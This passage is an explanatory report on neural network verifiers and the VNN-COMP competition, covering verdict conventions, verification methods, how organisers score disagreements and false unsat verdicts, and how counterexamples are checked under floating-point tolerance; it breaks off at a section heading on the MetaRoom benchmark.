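# Incorrect verdicts by neural network verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition

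## What does a neural network verifier claim, and when is its verdict incorrect?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some region, or to find an input that breaks the property. Testing cannot prove the property because even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone could run, so a verifier reasons about the whole region at once. People are interested in verifiers because a change to the input too small for a person to notice can greatly change a network's output. This matters when the network advises a pilot or reads road signs.

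Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Some of the published answers are wrong, including supposed proofs that are each refuted by a single concrete input. The results take some care to read because the names of the verdicts are counterintuitive.

### A property written backwards

VNN-COMP calls one verification task an instance. It consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property has an input part, which fixes the allowed region, and an output part, which fixes what the network must do there. In the notation of Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, slightly simplified, the verifier has to prove

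∀x: x ∈ φ ⇒ N(x) ∈ ψ

where N is the network, φ the set of allowed inputs and ψ the set of acceptable outputs. For an image classifier, φ might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and ψ every output in which the right label has the highest score. Another example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. There φ can cover all situations in which another plane is straight ahead and approaching, and ψ rules out any output that ranks a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option.

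The competition's files state the opposite:

∃x: x ∈ φ and N(x) ∉ ψ

The verifier is given a description of a counterexample, which is a concrete input in the allowed region that makes the network violate the property. This convention comes from satisfiability solvers, older programs that look for values satisfying a list of constraints. If some input fits the description, the property fails and the correct verdict is sat (for "satisfiable"). If no input fits, the property holds and the correct verdict is unsat, so a verifier that returns unsat is claiming to have proved the property. A tool that gives up returns unknown, and one that runs out of time gets a timeout, but neither result counts as a verdict.

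One file contains the instance's network in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and another contains its property in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the files are separate so that a verifier can work on the same network file that engineers deploy.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever writes the property has to negate it by hand. This is easy to get wrong. "The right label beats every other label" should become "at least one other label does as well or better". If the writer puts "all" instead of "at least one", the file describes a much rarer event, and a verifier may then correctly return unsat for a property nobody wanted. The competition does not count that as the tool's error, because a verdict is about what the files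 say, not what their author meant.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. They could be readings from two sensors. The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output here is the gap between the two readings, so a person can see that it never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to check this from the weights alone.

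Let the property be that y stays below 1.25. Written as a counterexample, in the style of the older VNN-LIB 1.0, it looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 1.25))
```

X0 and X1 are the two inputs, and the last line is the violation.

The simplest way to reason about all inputs at once is to propagate intervals through the network. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], and ReLU turns that into [0, 1] for h₁. The same range holds for h₂, so their sum y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a violation because 2 is above 1.25. It is loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons separately and ignores that they share their inputs. For y to reach 2, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 for one neuron and the reverse for the other.

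The remedy is to cut the region into pieces and bound each one.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 2 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 1.5 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 1.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 1 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 0 | 1 |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 1 |

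Splitting the square into halves lowers the bound to 1.5, which is still too high to rule out an output of 1.25. Splitting it into quarters lowers the bound to 1 in each quarter. The quarters cover the whole square, so no input can produce an output of 1.25. No counterexample exists, and the verdict is unsat.

If 1.25 is replaced with 0.9, the property is false, because the input (1, 0) gives an output of 1. Splitting the square more finely cannot prove the property, since some piece will always contain that corner, and a correct upper bound for that piece must be at least 1. The counterexamples fill two small triangles at corners of the square, which together make up one per cent of its area. The tool will keep splitting until it tries a point in one of these triangles or runs out of time. A hundred random tries would miss both triangles about 37 per cent of the time.

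### When a verdict is wrong

Suppose a bug halves every upper limit on a hidden neuron. With the threshold at 0.9, the tool computes a bound of 0.75 for each half of the square instead of 1.5, and returns unsat. This is a false unsat, which means an unsat verdict on an instance that has a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never returns a false unsat, and from here on "unsoundness" refers only to returning one.

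Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers unknown to everything is sound. A verifier is also complete if it reaches a verdict on every instance, given enough time. A tool that pushed intervals through the example network once and never split would be sound but incomplete, and it would have to return unknown for the threshold of 1.25. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that approximate methods can produce proofs, but that their failure to do so leaves the question open.

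Complete verification can take a great deal of computation. Each ReLU neuron is either active (passing its input on) or inactive (returning zero), and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) notes that N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations, which is about 10^90 for an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons. For networks in general, with arbitrary operations and properties, complete verification is undecidable, according to *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025). In practice, complete tools therefore run with a timeout. "Sound" and "complete" also usually describe a method on paper, and a program that implements a sound method can still have a bug.

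A tool that returns sat in VNN-COMP must also submit the input it found. If that input fails the organisers' check, it is an invalid counterexample. For the threshold of 0.9, the point (1.2, 0.1) is invalid because it lies outside the allowed square, and (0.9, 0.1) is invalid because its output is only 0.8. The sat verdict is still correct in this example, since real counterexamples exist in the corners, but the competition penalises the answer anyway. It counts both false unsat verdicts and sat verdicts without a valid counterexample as incorrect results, so a tool with fifty incorrect results may not have produced any false proofs.

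The two verdicts also differ in how an outsider can check them. Checking a sat verdict takes one run of the network on the submitted input, though rounding can cause trouble when the output is very close to the threshold. For unsat, the competition requires only the verdict, so checking it independently means redoing the proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes an alternative, in which a certificate records the tree of splits and gives a short list of numbers for each final piece, from which a checker can derive a contradiction. The last four rows of the table above serve the same purpose on a small scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, mention compulsory proofs only as a longer-term goal. Until proofs are required, a false unsat is normally discovered when somebody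 produces a counterexample.

Some unsat verdicts in the results are not meant as proofs. SobolBox, a 2026 entry by Sarthak Das, samples the network at many points, improves on the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns unsat if the resulting range contains no violation. This range can only be too narrow, so it can miss violations, and Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox returned 204 of them in the main track. NNV, an entry from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees alongside its exact methods.

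### What a typical tool does

Verifiers often begin by looking for a counterexample, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. *SoundnessBench* (2024), which introduces a set of test instances for verifiers, describes this check as common. The usual technique is projected gradient descent. The tool starts at a point in the region, computes which small change to the input would push the output fastest towards a violation, takes a step in that direction, and moves back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the region. In the example network, a search from (0.6, 0.3) quickly reaches the corner (1, 0). A search from (0.5, 0.5) may never move, because both hidden neurons are exactly zero there and software commonly treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero. A failed search therefore does not prove that the region contains no counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear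 Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) stresses that the task is to prove that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

If the search fails, the tool turns to bound propagation, of which the interval calculation above is the crudest form. Better versions carry linear expressions through the network in place of plain numbers. When the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l) is never below ReLU(z). In the example l = −1 and u = 1, which gives

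h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 for the whole square, without any splitting. Singh and colleagues give an example of a network with two hidden neurons, where intervals put one class score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the other between −1.3 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the first score is always higher. A method that tracks shared inputs proves that the first score exceeds the second by at least 0.11. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026, builds on linear bounds of this sort.

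Larger networks usually need splitting as well, and the systematic method is branch and bound. The tool keeps a list of unsettled pieces. It takes one and bounds the output there, discards the piece if the bound excludes a violation, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the piece and returns the parts to the list. Bunel and colleagues showed that several seemingly different earlier verifiers were all versions of this method. The tool can split the input region, as in the table, or split on a neuron's two states. If h₁ is active in the example, then h₂ must be zero and y is at most 1; the other case is symmetric, so this split needs two pieces instead of four. Swisa and Katz give a similarly small network in which splitting on one neuron lets the tool discard half the problem immediately, while splitting on the other gives two halves that both contain counterexamples, so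 it can discard neither. On a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN can handle tens of thousands of pieces simultaneously. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes, the whole procedure is sound provided that the bounding step is sound on every piece. A single wrong bound can discard the only piece that contains a counterexample.

Many tools use an outside solver, a general program for optimisation problems, for part of the work. They describe each neuron with linear inequalities and a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For h₁, writing z for x₁ − x₂, the inequalities are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ d and h₁ ≤ z + 1 − d. Setting d to 0 forces h₁ to be zero, and setting it to 1 forces h₁ to equal z, so the inequalities reproduce ReLU exactly on this region. The solver then maximises y. Letting d take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem easier and gives a looser but still valid bound. α,β-CROWN uses the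 exact form for smaller networks, and several of the 2026 entrants need a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver, so their verdicts depend on the solver's calculations as well as their own.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a baseline, show how much each part contributes. It runs a gradient search, then bound propagation, and never splits. In the main track it recorded 1,007 sat verdicts, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 unsat verdicts, compared with 1,982. Most counterexamples in these benchmarks are easy to find, so more elaborate methods help mainly with unsat verdicts, which come without evidence.

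### The competition

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 symposium, according to its website, and held its first edition in 2020 as a friendly comparison without a winner. Teams ran their tools on their own machines, which ranged from 4 processors to 40, so the timings weren't comparable. From 2021 the organisers, mostly university researchers, ran every tool on rented Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost. They also made ONNX and VNN-LIB the standard formats. Each team now supplies scripts that install its tool and run it on a given instance, and can choose a machine with or without a graphics processor.

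Instances come in sets called benchmarks. Tool teams propose many of the benchmarks, and other academics and companies such as Collins Aerospace propose some too. The proposer sets the time limit for each instance. In 2026 a benchmark on classifying sentences allowed 20 seconds per instance, while ACAS Xu allowed about two minutes. The networks that year ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, called the regular track. The rest go into an extended track, which is ranked separately.

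Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, and the organisers scored 3,618 instances (3,373 in the regular track and 245 in the extended track). Ladner and colleagues note that for most such instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

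## How does the competition decide who is right when tools disagree?

When one tool returns sat and another returns unsat on the same instance, one of them is wrong. According to Brix and colleagues' review of the first three competitions, the organisers generally know the correct answer only when somebody has produced a valid counterexample, which proves the instance is sat. In 2021 the organisers settled disagreements by comparing the tools' verdicts with one another, but since 2022 they have checked a concrete input instead.

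### Counting verdicts in 2021

The first competition, in 2020, needed no rule, because it had no winner and a disagreement cost nobody anything.

In 2021 the organisers introduced a ranking that awarded 10 points for a correct verdict and deducted 100 for an incorrect one. Tools that returned sat did not have to submit a counterexample. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, call how to judge incorrect results an "unexpected aspect" of that year. The organisers sent the results to the teams for review and sometimes reran a benchmark. They also ran random tests and a simple attack, which gave them some evidence of their own for the easiest instances. If these found a violation, a correct sat verdict earned only 1 point. For all other instances they had only the entrants' verdicts, and they considered two ways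 of using them.

Under voting, the organisers count the sat and unsat verdicts on an instance and assume that the majority is correct. Every tool in the minority gets the penalty.

Under the odd-one-out rule, the organisers penalise a verdict only if a single tool returned it and all the other tools that finished returned the opposite. They leave the instance out of the scoring if there are at least two tools on each side, or if only two tools finished and they disagree.

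Here is an invented example with five tools and five instances. Every instance has a counterexample, so the correct verdict is always sat, but the organisers don't know this. A dash means the tool reached no verdict.

| Instance | A | B | C | D | E | Voting | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsat | unsat | unsat | unsat | sat | E penalised | E penalised |
| 2 | unsat | unsat | unsat | sat | sat | D and E penalised | left out |
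| 3 | unsat | – | – | – | sat | tie | left out |
| 4 | sat | sat | unsat | sat | sat | C penalised | C penalised |
| 5 | unsat | – | – | – | – | A credited | A credited |

With 10 points for each credited verdict, a deduction of 100 for each penalty and nothing for a tie, the scores are:

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Score under voting | Score under odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 40 | 30 |
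| B | 1 of 3 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 0 of 3 | −80 | −90 |
| D | 2 of 3 | −80 | 20 |
| E | 4 of 4 | −190 | −90 |

Tool A wins under both methods despite being wrong four times out of five, while Tool E, which is never wrong, comes last under voting and joint last under odd-one-out. Odd-one-out is more cautious because it does not penalize D and E on instance 2, where voting deducts 100 points from each. But both methods penalize a correct tool when it alone disagrees with several others, as E does on instance 1.

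On a hard instance, most tools may time out, and then two false unsat verdicts are enough to override one correct sat verdict under either method. Two tools can also share a fault. Among the 2021 entrants, Debona was a modified copy of VeriNet, OVAL used a bounding method from α,β-CROWN, and five of the twelve teams' tools relied on the commercial solver Gurobi. Agreement between related programs is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, but both methods give them equal weight.

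### The shared third place

Bak and colleagues used odd-one-out for their published benchmark scores, although the later review by Brix and colleagues describes the 2021 rule as a majority vote. The choice of rule generally made little difference to the scores, but it mattered for third place, where OVAL, from the University of Oxford, and ERAN, from ETH Zurich, were almost tied.

The order of OVAL and ERAN also depended on how the organisers corrected for startup time. ERAN took about 7.1 seconds to start when it used a graphics processor and 3.7 seconds when it didn't. OVAL led ERAN by 582.0 points to 581.1 when the organisers applied a single correction to each tool, but ERAN led by 643.4 to 581.8 when they corrected each mode separately.

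The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. On one small benchmark, the best tool had only 164 points before rescaling, so one correct verdict there was worth about 6 points in the overall ranking. Keeping or dropping a single instance could therefore matter more than the 0.9-point gap between the two tools. Bak and colleagues report that, under the single correction, the method of judging incorrect results could affect which of the two came third. The organisers gave both teams third place. α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, in first and second, were well ahead.

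### What the 2021 mismatches were

The 2021 results list 58 mismatches: 26 for Marabou, 14 for Debona, 12 for NNV, 5 for NV.jl and 1 for Venus. The list is headed "Mismatched (Incorrect) Results", but Bak and colleagues warn that both methods are imperfect and that the mismatching tool may have been right. The mismatches are disagreements with other tools, and nobody established the correct verdict in each case.

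Some of these mismatches can be worked out from the published scores. The Verivital benchmark had 60 instances, all about handwritten-digit classifiers with pooling layers, which summarise small patches of an image. α,β-CROWN received credit for a verdict on every one, 53 unsat and 7 sat. Marabou received credit for 27 unsat verdicts and the same 7 sat verdicts, and finished with −2,260 points, which is exactly the total for 34 correct verdicts and 26 penalties. All of Marabou's mismatches therefore came from this benchmark, and in each case Marabou returned sat where α,β-CROWN returned unsat.

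NNV received credit for all 53 unsat instances, and its score of −168 implies seven penalties, which must have fallen on the seven sat instances. So NNV returned unsat for all 60. If the other tools were right, NNV's seven penalized verdicts were false unsats, while Marabou's 26 were false alarms, which this report does not count as unsoundness.

The organisers could have easily settled Marabou's 26 verdicts if the tool had been required to submit its counterexamples. They could have run the network once on each input and checked whether the output violated the property. Bak and colleagues drew the same conclusion and recommended a standard format for counterexamples in future competitions.

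### The burden of proof since 2022

The organisers made counterexamples compulsory in 2022. Under the new rule, when tools disagree, the organisers treat a sat verdict as correct if and only if the tool that returned it produces a valid counterexample (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*).

A tool that returns sat must save its counterexample to a file. If the counterexample passes the organisers' check, the instance is sat, and every tool that returned unsat gets the penalty. If no tool has submitted a valid counterexample, the unsat verdicts stand and the sat verdicts count as incorrect.

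If each tool saved a valid counterexample with every sat verdict, this rule gives E 40 points and A −280 in the invented example. Only instance 5 is still scored incorrectly, because A was the only tool to reach a verdict there and so no other tool refuted its unsat verdict.

In 2022, the Cifar Biasfield benchmark had 72 instances for checking whether an image classifier could withstand a certain kind of distortion. CGDTest, from a team at the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI, and VeraPak, from a team led by Utah State University, both returned unsat for all of them. On instance 8, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet each submitted a valid counterexample, so the organisers penalised both CGDTest and VeraPak under this rule.

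On the other 71 instances, no tool produced a counterexample, so CGDTest and VeraPak each received credit for 71 proofs. CGDTest finished the benchmark with 731 points, just behind α,β-CROWN with 736. But CGDTest's own team describes it as a testing algorithm. It uses gradient descent to look for an input that meets given constraints, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in a benchmark of 98 instances on bigger image classifiers. CGDTest again returned unsat every time. MN-BaB and VeriNet refuted three of these verdicts with counterexamples, and CGDTest received credit for the other 95, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 69. On at least three instances, CGDTest was the only tool to reach a verdict, and the published results list those instances as unsat based solely on its answer. Many or all of the 95 verdicts may be correct, but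 CGDTest's answers are not evidence for them.

The rule therefore works only if a benchmark contains counterexamples and some tool finds them. Brix and colleagues note in their review that if no instance in a benchmark is sat, nobody can show that a program that always returns unsat immediately is unsound. They suggest requiring some share of sat instances in each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark of 98, had removed images that a strong attack could break. When it proposed a related benchmark for 2024, it kept about 18 per cent of instances with known adversarial examples, partly to expose unsound tools.

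### A correct verdict that lost points

The rule can also penalise a tool that is right. The clearest example comes from a 2022 Collins Aerospace benchmark of networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining working life from sensor readings.

Only two tools reached a verdict on instance 20. α,β-CROWN returned sat, and CGDTest returned unsat after about four and a half seconds. α,β-CROWN was right, but the version its team entered did not save the counterexample to disk. The organisers had nothing to check, so they penalised α,β-CROWN and let CGDTest's verdict stand.

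After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team supplied a counterexample proving that the instance was sat. The organisers changed the instance's label in the published results and explained the episode in two notes, but did not change the scores. The benchmark totals imply that CGDTest kept 12 points for its false unsat, 10 for the verdict and 2 for being the fastest tool. This was the only unsat verdict CGDTest received credit for on the benchmark.

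The episode had little effect on the ranking. CGDTest already had 15 other penalties on this benchmark and a total of −984, which the organisers count as zero, so another penalty would have made no difference. α,β-CROWN finished the benchmark with 612 points. With credit for instance 20, it would have had 724, just behind the leader, nnenum, with 727. α,β-CROWN still won the competition by more than 250 points.

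The one incorrect result that the official list gives α,β-CROWN is for this instance, and it carries an asterisk and a note that the verdict was correct. CGDTest's false unsat on the same instance is not among the 41 incorrect results listed for that tool.

The 2021 method would have handled this instance better. Two tools finished and disagreed, so the organisers would have excluded it under odd-one-out. But a tool in E's position in 2021 had no way to defend a correct verdict. In 2022 the α,β-CROWN team could have avoided the penalty by saving a file, and it fixed the fault in a later version.

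### Why the burden stays on sat

The organisers have never defended the rule at length. Every competition report from 2022 to 2026 gives the same reason, that the correct verdict for an instance is generally not known in advance. The rule makes sense because a counterexample is much easier to supply and check than a proof. Brix and colleagues suggest an extra category for tools that can support an unsat verdict with a checkable proof.

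The 2021 approach had also left the organisers with dozens of disagreements they couldn't resolve. Müller and colleagues report that, after the change, the compulsory counterexample files often let them determine the correct answer and identify the faulty tool. They single out CGDTest, which often returned unsat when other tools had found counterexamples.

There is also a good reason to refuse late evidence. Every tool runs under the same time limit, and a team that could submit counterexamples afterwards might search for weeks on any machine it liked. But refusing late evidence means the scores can preserve an error that everyone knows about. The organisers did want to hear about mistakes, and on the VNN-COMP (2022) website they link to the results and ask readers to help audit them.

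### Missing and unreadable counterexamples after 2022

The burden of proof has stayed the same since 2022, but the organisers have had to decide several times what counts as submitting a counterexample.

In 2023 each counterexample file was supposed to contain both the input and the network's output. Some tools left out the output, and others gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) admit in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the rules were ambiguous about this. The organisers ignored the stated outputs and judged each counterexample by the output their reference execution produced from its input. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

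A missing input still counted against the tool. The 2023 list of penalties is titled "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Unlike the 2022 list, it does not mark which penalties were for missing files. The list also omits Marabou, although the report acknowledges in a footnote that the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on one type of network.

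The file format caused a bigger problem the following year. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers penalised NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, for correct results in an unexpected format. NeuralSAT received credit for 489 instances in the regular track but finished last with a score of zero. The organisers later added corrected results in an appendix and said they would give such answers no points, instead of a penalty, in future.

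By 2025 the main difficulty was numerical, because a counterexample can be valid under one calculation and narrowly fail under another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives two rankings, which differ in how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth in one ranking, and they swapped places in the other.

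Before 2026, an accepted counterexample earned points for the tool that submitted it and proved every unsat verdict on that instance wrong. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a new category for inputs that lie inside the allowed region but produce an output that meets the conditions for a violation only within a small tolerance. Such an input still earns its tool full points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise tools that returned unsat. If nobody submits a stronger counterexample, a sat verdict and an unsat verdict on the same instance can both receive full points, and the organisers do not decide which is correct.

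## When does a submitted counterexample count as valid?

Since 2022, a single accepted counterexample has made every unsat verdict on its instance count as incorrect, so the organisers need a precise test for accepting counterexamples. In 2025 they published results under two versions of the test, which differed only by a tolerance of 0.000001. The regular track had 62 incorrect results under one version and 495 under the other.

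### The check, step by step

A tool that returns sat writes its counterexample to a file, in a format similar to VNN-LIB, with one value for each network input. The organisers' program tests whether these values lie in the allowed region. It then runs the network on them with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing ONNX files, and tests whether the outputs of this reference execution fit the description of a violation.

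In the two-sensor network from the first section, the output y is the gap between the readings, and y ≥ 0.9 is a violation. Suppose a tool submits (0.95, 0.03). Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the input is in the region. The reference execution gives h₁ = 0.92, h₂ = 0 and y = 0.92, which is above 0.9, so the counterexample is valid.

Many properties have more than one condition on the output. For a classifier with 100 labels, the file lists 99 alternative violations, one for each wrong label that might score at least as high as the right one, and a counterexample needs to satisfy only one. Other properties require several conditions to hold together. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, a counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. SAT ReLU is a known-answer benchmark, for which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the instances so that the correct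 verdicts are known in advance.

The file can also contain the outputs the tool calculated, but the organisers have ignored these since 2023. In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues still added an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs. The 2025 and 2026 reports repeat the rule but don't mention such a ranking.

It makes sense to ignore the stated outputs. If they match the reference execution, they add no evidence, and if they don't, accepting them would mean trusting the program being tested over the organisers' own calculation. A tool that reports the right input with the wrong output has still found a violation. But a mismatch can be a useful warning that the tool and the organisers are not computing quite the same thing.

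### Why the same input can give different outputs

Computers store most numbers only approximately. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, the next number after 1 that can be stored is about 1.00000012, so the computer has to round anything in between to one or the other.

Suppose a neuron adds 1, 0.00000005 and 0.00000005, whose exact sum is 1.0000001. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 1.00000005 down to 1, adds the last number, and rounds down to 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0000001, and then rounds 1.0000001 up to 1.00000012. If an output of at least 1.0000001 counts as a violation, only the second order of addition produces one.

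Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result, and both results follow the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. The order depends on the machine and its software. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and combines their partial sums, while an ordinary processor may add numbers in groups of eight or sixteen. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Software may also merge neighbouring layers before running the network, which leaves the function mathematically unchanged but changes where the rounding happens.

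VNN-COMP tools run on different hardware and software. In 2025, four of the seven tools ran on machines with a graphics processor and three on machines without one. α,β-CROWN does its calculations in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and NNV runs in MATLAB. The organisers then replay every counterexample in ONNX Runtime.

The differences are usually tiny. One 32-bit operation can be off by about 0.00000006 times its result. In the CORA benchmark's networks for small colour photographs, each neuron in the first layer adds up 3,072 terms. If the sizes of those terms total 1, the rounding errors could in theory add up to about 0.0002. In practice most of them cancel, and the total error is more typically a few millionths or less. Later layers can shrink or magnify this error.

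Errors of this size matter only when the output is very close to the threshold. A tool can often avoid the problem by looking for a violation with a larger margin. In the two-sensor network, the input (1, 0) gives an output 0.1 above the threshold of 0.9, which is too large a margin for rounding error to erase. But a search that stops at the first violation it finds may return one that is just past the threshold.

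For some properties, every counterexample also lies exactly on the limit of a constraint. In SAT ReLU, each input represents a true-or-false value, and the second output, y₂, is positive whenever any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Because the network's output changes continuously, y₂ cannot be negative even when every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample must satisfy y₂ ≤ 0, so y₂ has to equal 0. If the organisers required every counterexample to meet its constraints by a safety margin, they would reject all the counterexamples in this benchmark.

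Rounding can also push an input out of the allowed region. For example, a property may limit an input to at most 0.1, but the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Gradient searches often move inputs to their limits, so a tool can easily submit this value. If the organisers' program compares it with exactly 0.1, the input fails the check.

### How a tolerance changes the problem

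Ladner and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of accepting a counterexample that misses a constraint by a very small amount, on the grounds that this can change the correct verdict.

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x on inputs from 0 to 1, and a violation is defined as y ≥ 1.00005. The output never exceeds 1, so no counterexample exists and the correct verdict is unsat. If the organisers accept outputs that miss the threshold by up to 0.0001, however, every input from 0.99995 to 1 passes as a counterexample. The instance would then count as sat, and a tool that had correctly proved it unsat would receive a penalty.

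A tolerance on the inputs can do more damage, because the network may magnify it. If the network were f(x) = 100x, letting x exceed its limit by 0.0001 would raise the highest possible output by 0.01. Many image benchmarks also use very small input regions. A common choice lets each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, vary by 1/255 in either direction. A tolerance of 0.0001 would widen each pixel's range by about 2.5 per cent, and a counterexample could use the extra room in thousands of pixels at once.

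A check without tolerance can reject a real violation because the organisers' machine added numbers in a different order than the tool did. The tool then gets a penalty for a correct verdict, and any false unsat on the same instance may go undetected.

The competition reports contain little about how the organisers judged counterexamples before 2025. In 2021 tools didn't submit counterexamples, so there was nothing to check. The rules for 2022, 2023 and 2024 require a valid counterexample but give no numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues later wrote that previous editions had allowed violations within a fixed tolerance, but didn't give its size.

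### Two sets of results in 2025

During the 2025 evaluation, the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues write that they had not found this issue in previous competitions. The fixed tolerance used in earlier years may have masked it.

The organisers responded by publishing two sets of results. In the first, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when they ran it. In the second, they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track.

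| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 | Where the increase came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

The benchmark totals show that all 433 additional incorrect results were unsat verdicts. Each earned points in the first set and a penalty in the second. They came from four of the 16 regular-track benchmarks. The other 12 and all nine extended-track benchmarks had identical results in both sets.

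#### CIFAR-100

The CIFAR-100 benchmark tests whether two image classifiers keep the right label when someone slightly alters a photograph. NNV returned unsat on 190 of the 200 instances and received no credit for any sat verdict. With zero tolerance, it had no penalties, so it won the benchmark with 1,900 points. α,β-CROWN came second with 1,290 points, for 100 unsat verdicts and 29 sat verdicts.

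With the small tolerance, 19 of NNV's unsat verdicts became incorrect. A correct verdict earned 10 points that year and an incorrect one lost 150, so NNV's total fell to −1,140 and NNV dropped from first to last among the five tools with results on the benchmark.

The second result is much more plausible. The α,β-CROWN team kept instances with known adversarial examples in this benchmark, and they made up around 18 per cent of it, or about 36 of the 200 instances. NNV returned unsat on all but ten instances. If the 18 per cent figure is right, at least about 26 of its unsat verdicts were false, and even the second set of results missed some of them.

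This benchmark is also why NNV and nnenum swapped places in the overall ranking. After rescaling, NNV's score on CIFAR-100 fell from 100 to 0, and its overall score fell from 796.4 to 697.3. nnenum moved up to fifth place with 740.8 points, although none of its verdicts had changed.

#### SoundnessBench

The 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench instances. The benchmark's proposers had hidden a counterexample in each one, so unsat was always wrong. α,β-CROWN, whose team also proposed the benchmark, received credit for a sat verdict on all 50. CORA returned unsat on 18 instances and never received credit for a sat verdict. NeuralSAT returned unsat on 12 and received credit for sat on 30.

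| Tool | Credited sat verdicts | False unsat verdicts | Points, zero tolerance | Points, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

With the tolerance set to zero, the organisers awarded 300 points for 30 false unsat verdicts. All of CORA's points on this benchmark came from wrong answers. With the small tolerance, all 30 verdicts incurred penalties, which is the right result here.

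#### MetaRoom
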